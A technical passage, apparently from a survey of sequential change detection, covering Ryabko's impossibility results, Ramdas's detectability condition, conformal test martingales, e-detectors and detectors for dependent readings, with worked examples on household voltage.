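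The difficulty extends beyond long, hidden patterns. Ryabko notes that the same proof applies to the question of whether two processes produce 0 equally often, which depends only on their marginal distributions.

### A process designed to defeat the test

The proof assumes that an asymptotically correct test exists and uses its answers to construct a process. On this process, the test's average answer never converges, even though both sequences come from it. The process has a hidden counter that, at each step, returns to zero with probability $\delta$, for example 0.9, and otherwise goes up by one. The reading depends only on the counter and, later in the construction, on some hidden switches.

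1. Let the reading be 1 whatever the counter shows. Two such records contain only ones, so a correct test must answer "same" by some time $t_0$, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Choose a level $k_0$ that the counter cannot reach from zero by time $t_0$. Define two processes that both give 1 up to this level. Above it, process U gives 0 and process D still gives 1. They are different processes, so the test must answer "different" by some later time $t_1$.
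3. Combine U and D into a single process with a switch that has two equally likely positions, up and down. The switch determines whether the readings follow U or D between $k_0$ and a higher level $k_1$, which the counter cannot reach by time $t_1$. The process resets the switch only when the counter passes $k_1$.
4. Run this process twice, independently. Half the time, the two switches start in different positions, and at time $t_1$ the records look exactly like one from U and one from D. The test then answers "different", which is wrong. To be correct in the long run, it must return to "same" by some time $t_2$.
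5. Add another switch at a higher level, then another, without end.

Ryabko shows that the resulting process is a B-process. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average answer falls below 0.29 and rises above 0.355 infinitely often, while the correct answer is always 0. This contradicts the assumption that the test is asymptotically correct, so no such test exists.

These processes are very unlike a voltage record. Suppose the test settles on "same" after 100 readings of ones. The proof can then use $k_0 = 102$, and the counter exceeds this level with probability $0.1^{103}$, so process U produces a 0 about once in $10^{103}$ readings. Until a 0 appears, the records of U and D are identical, so the test cannot change its answer before roughly that time. A meter that had taken one reading a minute since the Big Bang would have about $7 \times 10^{15}$ readings. The argument works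 only for $\delta$ above about 0.82, so a milder choice does not make the process much more realistic. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all stationary ergodic processes, but it does not estimate how often a sensible test would be wrong on a real series.

### A simpler obstacle to limiting false alarms

A much more ordinary process causes problems if the test must also keep its false-alarm rate below a set level. Ryabko considers a Markov process with a memory of one reading. It starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and at each reading switches to the other value with a small probability $s$.

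If a process starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and switches value with probability $s = 1/10{,}000$ at each step, a record of 1,000 readings contains no switch about 90% of the time. For two independent records of this process, there is therefore about a 41% chance that one is all zeros and the other all ones. This chance approaches one half as $s$ shrinks. A test that keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% for every value of $s$ can therefore never return "different" for such a pair, however long the records are, so it cannot distinguish a process that always gives 0 from one that always gives 1.

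The same switching series is a problem for an online detector that always raises an alarm within 60 readings when constant zeros change to constant ones. If the series starts at 0, its first run of ones lasts at least 60 readings with probability 99.4%, so the detector almost certainly raises a false alarm by the end of those 60 readings. Something similar could happen in a house with a heat pump that runs from November to March. Having the pump on or off is normal, but a reference sample from July only includes readings with it off.

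Ryabko shows that an eventually correct test for Markov chains does exist if the false-alarm rate doesn't have to be fixed. Dependence in an ergodic Markov chain fades exponentially, so a test can use a threshold that shrinks slowly enough for the errors to eventually disappear. How long that takes can't be known in advance, because it depends on $s$.

### Locating a change and detecting one

Ryabko and Ryabko also show that one can estimate the position of a change in a record known to contain one. Their method splits the record at each candidate time, estimates the distributional distance between the two parts, and chooses the split with the largest estimated distance.

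Suppose a record of 1,000 readings changes after reading 600, and the distributions before and after the change are a distance $d$ apart. A split at 300 compares normal readings with a mixture in which 400 of 700 readings are new, so the distance is about $0.57d$. A split at 800 compares a mixture in which 600 of 800 readings are normal with only new readings, so the distance is $0.75d$. The distance reaches $d$ only at 600. With enough readings, the estimated distances show the same peak.

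The proof assumes the change is at least a fixed fraction of the record's length from either end. As the record grows, the error in the estimated position becomes negligible relative to that length. In a year of data, a 1% error is still more than three days, and the theorem does not give the amount of data needed to reach 1%. The method works on a finished record, so detection delay does not apply.

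Locating a change only requires comparing splits with one another. Detecting one also requires a threshold for how large the peak distance could be by chance, because some split has the largest distance even in a record without a change. That threshold depends on how quickly the frequencies settle, which is unknown. Ryabko and Ryabko conclude that one can tell where a change happened if there was one, but cannot in general tell whether there was one.

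Ryabko's later work with Azadeh Khaleghi, which the 2019 book summarises, extends this to several changes:

- If the number of changes is known, one can locate all of them. The algorithm finds a candidate in each short stretch of the record, then keeps the candidates with the largest distance between the readings on either side.
- If the number is unknown but the changes are at least a known distance apart, one can produce a ranked list of candidates. With enough data, the true changes come first, but nothing marks where they end and the spurious ones begin. If changes are at least a tenth of the record apart, the list needs at most ten entries.
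- If the number of distinct laws is also known, one can work out the number of changes as well. Ryabko's example is a text by two authors who each wrote many separate passages.

In each case, some outside knowledge replaces the missing threshold.

### Independent readings

The difficulty largely disappears if readings are independent. If two records of 1,000 independent readings come from the same binary process, the chance that one is all zeros and the other all ones is below $10^{-600}$, whatever the probability of a 1. Such a pair was uninformative for the switching series, but under independence it is overwhelming evidence that the records come from different processes.

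*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a general version of this contrast. If each round brings one independent reading from each of two streams, a single test can keep its total chance of a false alarm below any chosen level and still detect any difference between the two distributions with probability 1. For binary readings, the test only needs to track the difference between them, which averages zero if the distributions are the same. Ryabko proved that whether the two distributions are the same is undecidable for stationary ergodic processes.

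Ramdas also gives an exact condition for when a change in a stream of independent readings is detectable. The normal law belongs to a known class $P$ and the new law to a known class $Q$, but the monitor does not know which member of either class applies. A change is detectable if, for any target $\gamma$, some detector has an average run length (ARL) of at least $\gamma$ and a chance of at most $n/\gamma$ of a false alarm within $n$ readings. For every new law, the worst-case average delay must also become negligible relative to $\gamma$ as $\gamma$ grows.

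Such detectors exist if and only if there is a list of events $B_1, B_2, \dots$, each about a finite block of $n_m$ readings, such that every new law $Q$ satisfies

$$Q^{n_m}(B_m) > \sup_P P^{n_m}(B_m)$$

for at least one $m$. In words, every possible change makes some event on the list more probable than it is under any normal law.

For example, suppose a healthy sensor gives a constant but unknown reading between 0 and 1, and a faulty one gives readings that vary. A single reading cannot reveal a fault, because any value between 0 and 1 could be a healthy sensor's constant. But two successive readings differ with positive probability if the sensor is faulty and never if it is healthy, so the list needs only one event, "the two readings differ". If a fault makes the reading 1 instead of 0 in 1% of cases, two readings differ with probability 0.0198, and Ramdas's bound on the average delay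 is about 101 readings.

The list must be countable, meaning that its events can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A detector can then give every event a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Conversely, any working detector provides such a list, because "an alarm by reading $n$" is one event for each $n$. When the condition holds, the delay for any particular new law needs to grow only like $\log\gamma$.

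The condition can fail even for independent readings. In one of Ramdas's examples, each new law puts all its probability on some set of total length zero, where a normal law can put only a limited share. Each new law is easy to detect on its own, but no countable list can cover them all. This cannot happen with a meter that records a limited number of digits. If readings have countably many possible values, a change is detectable exactly when normal laws cannot come arbitrarily close to the new law, and blocks of two readings are always enough.

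The result fails without the limit on early false alarms. Ramdas constructs a detector for a change with no separating events. Its ARL is between $\gamma$ and $\gamma + 2$ under every normal law, and its worst-case average delay is at most two readings. Under most of the normal laws, it raises an alarm at the first reading almost half the time.

The result's worst case includes a change before the first reading, so a new law that could itself have been normal is never detectable in this sense. To detect a shift from one unknown mean to another, a monitor needs some normal readings first, as Yu and colleagues' threshold requires.

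A detector can work even if the monitor knows neither the constant of a healthy sensor nor the distribution of a faulty one. Detection becomes impossible when the laws are unknown and the dependence may also last arbitrarily long.

### Assumptions that restore a test

Several kinds of knowledge make it possible to test for a change in dependent data.

One possible assumption is a limit on how slowly dependence fades. If we know how quickly the frequencies settle, we can calculate how large a distance chance alone could produce at each record length, and use that as the threshold. For example, if we know that the switching series switches at least once in 100 readings on average, the chance that one of two 1,000-reading records is all zeros and the other all ones falls from 41% to about one in a billion. Many methods for dependent data rest on assumptions of this kind.

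A limit on dependence cannot be confirmed from data. A record of 1,000 zeros could come from a series that switches every 10,000 readings or from one that switches every million. Ryabko writes that nobody can verify such conditions against a general alternative such as stationarity, and that they are hard to judge informally.

A process with a memory of $k$ readings is a Markov chain whose states are blocks of $k$ readings, so an eventually correct test exists. But the switching series shows that no useful test can guarantee a fixed false-alarm rate, even with $k = 1$.

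This assumption can be partly checked. Some tests keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a memory of $k$ below a set level and eventually reject it if it is false. A record that passes may still be too short to reveal a longer memory. The tests must also assume stationarity, because no test works against every alternative. One alternative is always a process certain to produce exactly the observed record.

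**A minimum size for changes.** If every change moves the distributional distance by at least $g$, one can answer "different" whenever the estimated distance exceeds $g/2$. The estimate converges to the true distance, so the answer is eventually correct for all stationary ergodic processes. But this does not limit false alarms at any particular length, because a process that is always 0 and one that is always 1 are as far apart as two processes can be, and the switching series can look like that pair. One also cannot estimate $g$ from normal data, because it depends on changes that have not happened yet.

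Ryabko and Ryabko show that if the normal process is fully known, a test can hold its false-alarm rate at any chosen level for every record length and eventually detect any other stationary ergodic process. One can set the test's threshold by calculating how far records of each length typically stray from the known law. A long reference sample does not provide the same guarantee, because one cannot tell from the sample how far it has strayed from the true law.

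Given a record of normal behaviour and a record of a particular fault, we can assign a third record to whichever is closer in distributional distance. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that this method makes only finitely many errors as all three records grow. The first two records must come from different processes, and the third must come from one of those two, so the method cannot recognise a new kind of fault.

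| What is known | Eventually correct answer | Fixed false-alarm rate | Can data check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how slowly dependence fades | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory of at most $k$ readings | Yes | No | Can refute it, not confirm it |
| Minimum size of change | Yes | No | No |
| The normal law | Yes | Yes | Can refute it, not confirm it |
| Examples of both laws | Yes | No | Not that the third record matches one of them |

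Ryabko's general criterion explains the "No" entries for memory and minimum size. For readings with finitely many values, a test of a hypothesis against all other stationary ergodic processes can have a fixed false-alarm rate only if, whenever processes that satisfy the hypothesis approach a limiting process, every ergodic process that the limit could turn out to be also satisfies it. The hypothesis that both records come from the same process fails this condition. As $s$ shrinks to zero, two switching series approach a limit in which each record is constant forever, and the two constants differ with probability one half.

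A monitor who cannot check these assumptions from the data has to judge them from knowledge of the process. Ryabko recommends qualitative, natural and simple assumptions, such as independence, because people who know an application can often say whether they hold. It is harder to say whether dependence in household voltage fades within an hour or a season. No counterpart of Ramdas's exact condition yet exists for dependent readings. Ramdas expects that one would need events whose probabilities are conditional on earlier readings.

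## Guarantees that hold when readings are independent

Ramdas's condition determines which changes in independent readings are detectable, but monitoring also requires a detector with a known false-alarm rate. Conformal test martingales provide one for any distribution of the readings. They use only the ranks of the readings, so they require no reference sample or simulated threshold.

### Turning readings into p-values

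When the reading $x_n$ arrives, the monitor ranks it among all $n$ readings so far and converts the rank into a p-value:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : x_i < x_n\} + \theta_n\, \#\{i \le n : x_i = x_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The second count includes the new reading itself, so it is at least 1. If the fourth reading is higher than exactly two of the first three, its p-value is a random number between 0.5 and 0.75.

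Readings are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. Vovk (2020) shows in *Testing randomness* that if the readings are exchangeable, these p-values are independent of one another and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the readings. For example, three different readings can arrive in six equally likely orders, so the third is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest, whichever of the first two was higher. The random number $\theta_n$ then spreads the p-value evenly within the corresponding third of the interval.

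Independent readings from a single distribution are exchangeable. The tosses of a randomly chosen biased coin, the earlier example of a process that is not ergodic, are also exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by choosing a distribution at random and then drawing independent readings from it, so assuming exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming independence.

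The readings don't have to be numbers, because a score function can convert each image, text or window into a number for the monitor to rank.

### Betting that the p-values are not uniform

A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each reading, the gambler chooses a betting function $f$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. After the reading, the gambler's capital is multiplied by $f(p_n)$, where $p_n$ is the reading's p-value. If the p-values are uniform, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. The capital over time is a conformal test martingale.

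One simple choice is the linear bet $f(p) = 1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses it with $\varepsilon$ equal to −1, 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the payoff ranges from 0.5 for the lowest possible rank to 1.5 for the highest, so the gambler profits if readings start to rise. The table shows this bet applied to eight invented voltages that jump after the fourth, with $\theta_n$ fixed at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

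| Voltage | Lower readings so far | p-value | Payoff | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234.8 | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 235.1 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 234.6 | 0 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 234.9 | 2 of 4 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 237.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| 237.3 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.86 |
| 236.9 | 4 of 7 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 2.13 |
| 237.5 | 7 of 8 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 3.05 |

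The seventh voltage is two volts above the old level but adds little evidence of a change, because the monitor now also ranks it against the two changed readings before it. The longer a change goes undetected, the more changed readings enter the comparison, and the less unusual each new one looks.

The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold $c$. Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, limits the false alarms:

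$$\mathbb{P}(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le 1/c,$$

where $S_n$ is the capital after $n$ readings. To see why, suppose that the gambler stops on reaching 100 and that this happens with probability $q$. No stopping rule can raise the average capital in a fair game above the starting 1. The gamblers who stop contribute at least $100q$ to that average, so $q$ is at most 1%. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the probability of false alarm (PFA) at or below 1% over an unlimited stream, and a threshold of $1/\alpha$ keeps it at or below $\alpha$. With payoffs of at most 1.5, the capital needs at least 12 readings to get from 1 to 100.

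The gambler must bet on the ranks alone, because a bet on the readings themselves cannot gain anything if it is fair under every exchangeable law. For example, a bet on a coin of unknown bias might multiply the capital by $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails. To be fair for every bias, including coins that always show heads or always show tails, it must have $a = b = 1$, so the capital never changes. Vovk notes that any martingale that uses the full readings and is fair under every exchangeable law is constant. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove a stronger result for binary readings. Even if the game may be unfavourable to the gambler, the capital can never increase.

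### Late changes and restarted bets

When nothing changes, the typical capital shrinks, and the average stays at 1 only because a few extremely rare streams reach enormous capital. Under uniform p-values, the linear bet with $\varepsilon = 1$ lowers the log of the capital by 0.045 nats per reading on average, so after 1,000 normal readings the capital is typically about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. If the series then changes and every bet multiplies the capital by the maximum of 1.5, reaching 100 still takes about 123 readings.

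Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the time of the change. In their example, readings are uniform between 0 and 1 until the change and then have a density proportional to $e^x$. The gambler uses exactly that density as the betting function, so it suits the change perfectly. Each normal reading still lowers the log of the gambler's wealth by 0.041 nats on average, and no reading can raise it by more than 0.459, so the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. With one reading a minute and a change after a year, that is about 33 days.

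Vovk, Petej and colleagues slow the losses with the Simple Jumper, which divides the capital among the three bets $\varepsilon = -1$, 0 and 1. Before each reading, it pools 1% of each share and redistributes the pool equally. The share at $\varepsilon = 0$ doesn't bet, so the capital after 1,000 readings is at least about 0.0004. This lower bound still falls exponentially as the stream continues.

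A better remedy is to let new gamblers join. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo restart the evidence at each possible change time. In betting terms, a new gambler with a capital of 1 joins before every reading and bets on all readings from then on. The detector adds up their capital and raises an alarm when the total reaches $\gamma$. If all gamblers place the same bets, the total follows a simple recursion:

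$$M_n = f(p_n)\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

For the eight voltages in the table, the successive totals are 1.00, 2.50, 2.33, 3.75, 6.65, 10.84, 13.53 and 20.88. By the last voltage, the gamblers have brought in only 8.

Because the bets are fair, the total capital at the alarm is on average at most the amount the gamblers have brought in, which is the number of readings. The total at the alarm is at least $\gamma$, so the average number of readings before a false alarm, called the average run length (ARL), is also at least $\gamma$. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo define an e-detector as any non-negative process whose average at any stopping time is at most the average stopping time.

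One can monitor the capital of the most successful gambler instead of the total. This gives a version of Page's cumulative-sum statistic, while the total gives a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The total is always at least as large, so with the same threshold it raises the alarm no later. If every bet returns the stake, the total grows by 1 per reading and reaches the threshold exactly on time, whereas the maximum stays at 1 and never reaches it. *E-detectors* therefore recommends the total when there is no good normal sample for setting a tighter threshold.

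Restarts can also limit the PFA. If later gamblers start with less capital, so that all the starting capitals add up to at most 1, Ville's inequality applies to the gamblers' combined wealth. Gamblers who join late then start with very little, so late changes take longer to detect under a PFA bound.

### Choosing the bet and the score

These guarantees limit false alarms for any bet and any fixed score, but a poor choice of either can make a detector miss changes entirely. Linear bets respond only to a shift in the average p-value. If the readings become more variable around the same mean, the p-values gather near 0 and 1, their average stays near 0.5, and the linear bet gains nothing on average.

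In *Betting on Moments*, Szabadváry (2026) replaces the straight line with higher-degree polynomials. The quadratic bet $1 + \varepsilon(6p^2 - 6p + 1)$ with $\varepsilon = 1$ multiplies the capital by 2 at either end of the interval and by 0.5 in the middle, so the capital grows when variance increases. Polynomials of degree three and four respond to skew and heavier tails. Combining several degrees in one bet multiplies the number of settings to track, so Szabadváry uses an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of degrees.

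The score matters at least as much. Vovk, Petej and colleagues tested several scores on chemical measurements of wines. They trained algorithms to predict the quality of 1,000 white wines, then ran detectors on a stream of 1,000 other white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They repeated this 1,000 times, shuffling the wines within each colour so that the stream was exchangeable until the change. The table gives the median number of red wines observed before the capital reached 100.

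| Score | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest white wine in the training set | 29 |
| Prediction error of a neural network, with its sign | 55 |
| Size of the same error, without its sign | 88 |
| Prediction error of a support vector machine, with its sign | 156 |
| Size of the same error, without its sign | 720 |

The restarted statistics had nearly the same delays as the simple capital in this test, with thresholds of 10,000 for the maximum and 1,000,000 for the total. The change came after only 1,000 wines, and the Simple Jumper had limited the losses until then.

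A test based on scores cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same. Suppose the score is the distance of a voltage from 235, and normal voltages fall equally often on either side. If they start to fall only above 235, at the same distances as before, the scores remain exchangeable and the p-values remain uniform, so no bet can gain. Song's proposition about representations covers this case. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that such changes exist even for a score that is optimal for prediction and uses full knowledge of how normal readings are distributed.

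### Delays close to the theoretical minimum

An unsuitable bet can also make a restarted detector very slow. In another of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's examples, uniform readings become concentrated around the middle of the interval after about $\sqrt{\gamma}$ readings, and the gamblers use the linear bet with $\varepsilon = 1$. The new p-values still average 0.5 at first, so the bet earns nothing, and the delay is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma}$. For an ARL of a million, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is 1,000, whereas $\log\gamma$ is about 14.

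Dividing the capital among several bets at the start of the stream does not solve the problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example with two bets, one on a rise and a milder one on a fall. On normal readings, the bet on a rise loses about 0.041 nats per reading and the milder bet about 0.010. By the time the readings rise, nearly all the capital is on the bet on a fall, and evidence for a rise must first reverse this imbalance. The delay of the earlier statistics they analyse again grows like $\sqrt{\gamma}$, even though these statistics compare the current capital with its past values.

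Their own method gives every new gambler a fresh division among the bets. It also learns the score from the stream, in three steps:

1. The detector ranks each reading as usual and divides the stream into short blocks.
2. At the end of each block, it makes a histogram of the ranks in that block.
3. During the next block, it reorders the rank positions so that those most common in the last block count as the highest.

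For example, after an increase in variance, ranks near both ends become common, so the reordering moves them to the top. The gamblers then only need bets that favour high ranks, whatever the change was.

The learning must use earlier ranks, not the readings themselves. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas illustrate why with a score that gives 0 to every value that has already occurred and 1 to any new value. If readings never repeat, the newest one always ranks highest, even when nothing has changed, and every bet on high ranks wins.

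*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) introduces a general framework for detecting a change when the laws before and after it are both unknown and belong to the same class. For independent readings and an ARL of at least $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is large, the paper proves that the delay is at most about $\log\gamma$ divided by the KL divergence, provided the change comes after many more than $\log\gamma$ readings but far fewer than $\gamma$. It also proves that no detector with the same ARL and the same limit on early false alarms has a smaller leading term, even one designed for the two laws, so not knowing the laws adds no delay to first order. For the earlier example, a jump of 1.2 standard deviations in the mean, the leading term at an ARL of 10,000 is about 13 readings.

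The theorem concerns very large $\gamma$. The histogram has at most $(\log\gamma)^{1/8}$ bins, rounded down to a power of two, so it has a single bin until $\log\gamma$ reaches 256, an ARL of about $10^{111}$. With one bin, the reordering does nothing. At any realistic ARL, the algorithm with these settings therefore bets that raw ranks will be high, so it can detect a rise of 1.2 but gains nothing on average from a fall of 1.2. Other settings could make the learning useful sooner, but the theorem does not cover them.

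The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it updates about $t^2/2$ bets at reading $t$. With one reading a minute, that is about a million updates per reading after a day and about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ after a year.

### What the simulations measured

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations test a simpler version with a fixed score. Every gambler makes the same fixed bet, which pays most at one end of the ranking, and later gamblers start with less capital to keep the PFA at or below 5%. The readings are independent and normal, with the same jump of 1.2. For each change time, they generated 50 streams and monitored each for at most five times as many readings after the change as before it. The table leaves out streams with a false alarm and counts an undetected change as a delay equal to this limit.

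| Normal readings before the change | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts | Detected without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | 1,250 (the limit) | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 38.5 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

Restarts clearly help. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas report detection up to about 350 times faster with restarts, but the detector without them reached the time limit in every setting in the table, so that ratio depends mostly on the limit.

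The median delays of 35 to 39 readings are three to four times the leading term, which is between 9 and 11 readings for these change times. The leading term leaves out the evidence needed to meet the 5% limit, and a fixed bet gains only part of the available 0.72 nats per reading. The delays hardly vary between 500 and 2,000 normal readings. This is consistent with logarithmic growth, but the range is too narrow to confirm it.

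The detector missed 72% of the changes that came after 250 normal readings. Readings from after the change soon make up a large share of the record, so the ranks return to normal before enough evidence accumulates. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If a change comes after three readings, only those three readings distinguish the stream from one that followed the new law all along. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for any fixed change time, no detector with a PFA below 1 for all distributions can be certain to detect every change.

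Another test used 1,000 streams of 2,000 readings with no change. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, the restarted detector raised a false alarm in one stream and the other detector in three. The limit applies to an endless stream, so a rate far below 5% is expected in 2,000 readings. The low rate also shows how much evidence the detector needs to guarantee that limit.

Another comparison used an ARL of 10,000 and divided each gambler's capital among five bets. Restarted evidence again gave shorter delays than the earlier conformal versions of the cumulative-sum and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, and the gap was wider for later changes. None of these simulations includes the learned scores or dependent readings.

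### Alarms on series that have not changed

The false-alarm guarantees assume that the readings are exchangeable until the change. A dependent series usually violates this assumption even before any change. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues show that a binary Markov process of any finite order is exchangeable only if its readings are independent with a fixed probability or are all the same.

Some conformal tests are designed to reject series whose readings depend on each other, even if the series never changes. In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) simulated two such series of coin tosses, in which each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 or 0.6. Their best martingale had almost as much capital as the likelihood ratio, which measures all the evidence for this dependence against independent fair tosses. With probability 0.9, the logarithm of the ratio grows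 by an average of 0.37 nats per toss, so the ratio typically reaches 100 after about 13 tosses. With probability 0.6, the average growth is 0.02 nats per toss, and reaching 100 typically takes about 230 tosses.

In a simplified version, the gambler bets that the next p-value will fall in the same half of the interval as the previous one. With a repeat probability of 0.9, the bet pays 1.8 times the stake for a repeat and 0.2 times otherwise. Each p-value is still uniform on its own, but the p-values are no longer independent.

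In the same experiments, the Simple Jumper performed poorly against these series because it is designed to detect p-values that stay high or low for a long time. An unchanged series can therefore pass one conformal test and fail another. Restarted detectors are more prone to false alarms, since a gambler may join at the start of a long run. For example, with the series that repeats with probability 0.9, the linear bet with $\varepsilon = 1$, and a threshold of 10,000, each 1 in a run of ones adds about 0.22 nats to a gambler's log capital, so 43 in a row are enough to raise that capital from 1 to 10,000. Such runs start about once in 1,700 readings, and adding the other gamblers' capital makes alarms more frequent. The guaranteed ARL of 10,000 therefore does not hold for this series.

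An alarm from a conformal test is thus evidence that the order of the readings matters. If the readings are independent, their order matters only when something has changed, but household voltage may set off an alarm just because each minute resembles the one before.

The assumption can also fail if the system being monitored keeps learning, because its early and late scores may differ even when the data do not. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this case.

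The absence of an alarm does not establish exchangeability either. If the first coin toss has a different bias from all later ones, the sequence is not exchangeable, but a single toss is too little evidence to detect this reliably. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues conclude that no test can have power against every departure from exchangeability, and they focus on Markov series. Their test compares the probability of the tosses under a mixture of all first-order Markov processes with their probability under the best-fitting coin with independent tosses. It eventually detects any Markov dependence while limiting false alarms for independent tosses, and they extend it to dependence on more than one previous toss. Like the conformal tests, it detects dependence even when nothing has changed.

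### Versions for dependent readings

The e-detector theorem itself requires bets that do not gain on average under normal behaviour, given everything that has happened so far, but it does not require independence. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo illustrate this with the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They describe normal play as an average difference of at most −1 and assume no game is decided by more than 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

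This approach allows the distribution to vary from game to game, but the condition on the average must hold after every possible history. An AR(1) process with mean 0 and a positive coefficient violates this condition. After a high reading the next one tends to be high too, so a bet placed then that the mean exceeds 0 tends to gain although nothing has changed. Designing bets that account for this dependence would require some knowledge of it.

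In *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions*, Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal (2025) use a reference sample of $n_0$ normal readings to estimate how often each value follows each other value. They assume that readings take finitely many values and that, both before and after the change, they follow a stationary, ergodic process in which each reading depends on the past only through the reading before it.

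To recognise an unknown new law, the detector uses a universal code, a compression method such as Lempel–Ziv that approaches the shortest possible description for any process in the class. If this code describes the recent readings in far fewer bits than a code based on the normal law, the law has probably changed. The detector raises an alarm when the number of bits saved over some recent stretch, minus a margin of $\lambda$ bits per reading, reaches a threshold.

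The margin must exceed the error in the estimated normal law and stay below the KL divergence rate between the new law and that estimate. This requires a known minimum size for changes, and it lengthens the delay, whose leading term is

$$\frac{\log_2 \gamma}{D - \lambda},$$

where $D$ is that divergence rate in bits per reading. Suppose fair tosses start to repeat the previous toss with probability 0.9. Then $D$ is 0.53 bits, and the delay for a $\gamma$ of 10,000 is about 25 tosses with no margin and 47 with a margin of 0.25 bits.

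The bound on the error probability has two terms. Raising the threshold reduces one of them. The other is the chance that the reference sample was unrepresentative, which only a longer sample can reduce. Gulaguli and colleagues assume that the sample is long enough to contain every pair of neighbouring values that can occur. A short sample from the slowly switching series in Ryabko's argument would probably break this assumption, because it would contain no switch. The estimated probability of a switch under normal behaviour would then be zero, so the first switch after the sample would raise an alarm at once.

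## Guarantees that hold when readings depend on one another

Dependence between readings can obscure a change, or it can be what changes. If household voltage moves to a new range, its marginal distribution changes, and the resemblance between neighbouring minutes makes that shift harder to judge. A grid that starts to oscillate may keep the same range of voltages, so the change has to be found in how one reading leads to the next. Gulaguli and colleagues' detector covers both kinds of change, but only for readings with finitely many values and a memory of one step. Detectors for continuous readings with longer memory usually cover only one kind.

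### Comparing the stream with a historical sample

*Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2026) treats dependence as a nuisance. Its monitor starts with $m$ historical readings that share a marginal distribution $F$. Later readings have the same marginal distribution until a change, and a different one, $F_*$, afterwards.

The method needs only a function $h(x, y)$ that measures how far apart two readings are, such as $|x - y|$. For an older window $A$ and a recent window $B$, it computes

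$$U(A, B) = 2\,\operatorname{avg}_{A,B} h \;-\; \operatorname{avg}_{A} h \;-\; \operatorname{avg}_{B} h,$$

where the first average runs over all pairs with one reading from each window, and the others run over pairs within one window. Suppose the older voltages are 234, 235 and 236 and the recent ones are 237 and 238. The average distance is 2.5 between the windows, 1.33 within the older one and 1 within the recent one, so $U = 5 - 1.33 - 1 = 2.67$. If the recent voltages were 234.5 and 235.5 instead, $U$ would be −0.67. For independent readings with no change, it averages zero.

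With $|x-y|$ as the distance, $U$ estimates the energy distance between the two distributions. If $h$ measures similarity instead, $-U$ estimates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) that other window-based detectors use. Every distance in a broad class has a matching similarity function that gives the same discrepancy up to a constant factor, so energy distance and MMD are versions of the same measure. With a suitable $h$, the detector can therefore respond to a change in spread or shape as well as in the mean.

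In most of their simulations, Boniece and colleagues use a distance that rises steeply for small differences between readings and levels off below 1 for large ones, so a single extreme reading cannot dominate the comparison. Since the method uses only distances, the readings can also be curves or networks.

### Three window schemes and a rising boundary

After each new reading, the monitor must choose which windows to compare. Suppose the historical sample has 300 readings, a change comes after 1,000 further readings, and 50 readings have arrived since.

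- The classical scheme compares the historical sample with everything since. Only 50 of the 1,050 later readings are new, and the discrepancy grows with the square of that share, so the signal is about 0.2% of its full size.
- The Page-type scheme also keeps the historical sample as the reference but tries every starting point for the recent window. One of its comparisons sets the 300 historical readings against exactly the 50 changed ones.
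- The full scheme tries every split of the record after the historical sample. One of its comparisons sets all 1,300 normal readings against the 50 changed ones, and the longer reference makes the comparison less noisy.

Trying every window costs more and creates more chances of a false alarm. Boniece and colleagues reduce the cost by trying only recent windows whose lengths shrink by about 10% at a time, which leaves 71 candidates after 10,000 readings. To limit false alarms, they use a boundary that depends on the window and rises with time. The detector raises an alarm when, for some recent window of $n$ readings and a reference of $L$ readings,

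$$|U| > c\,(m+k)^{1-\beta}\, n^{\beta-2}\left(1 + \frac{n}{L}\right)\log^{2-\beta}\!\left(e + \frac{k}{m}\right),$$

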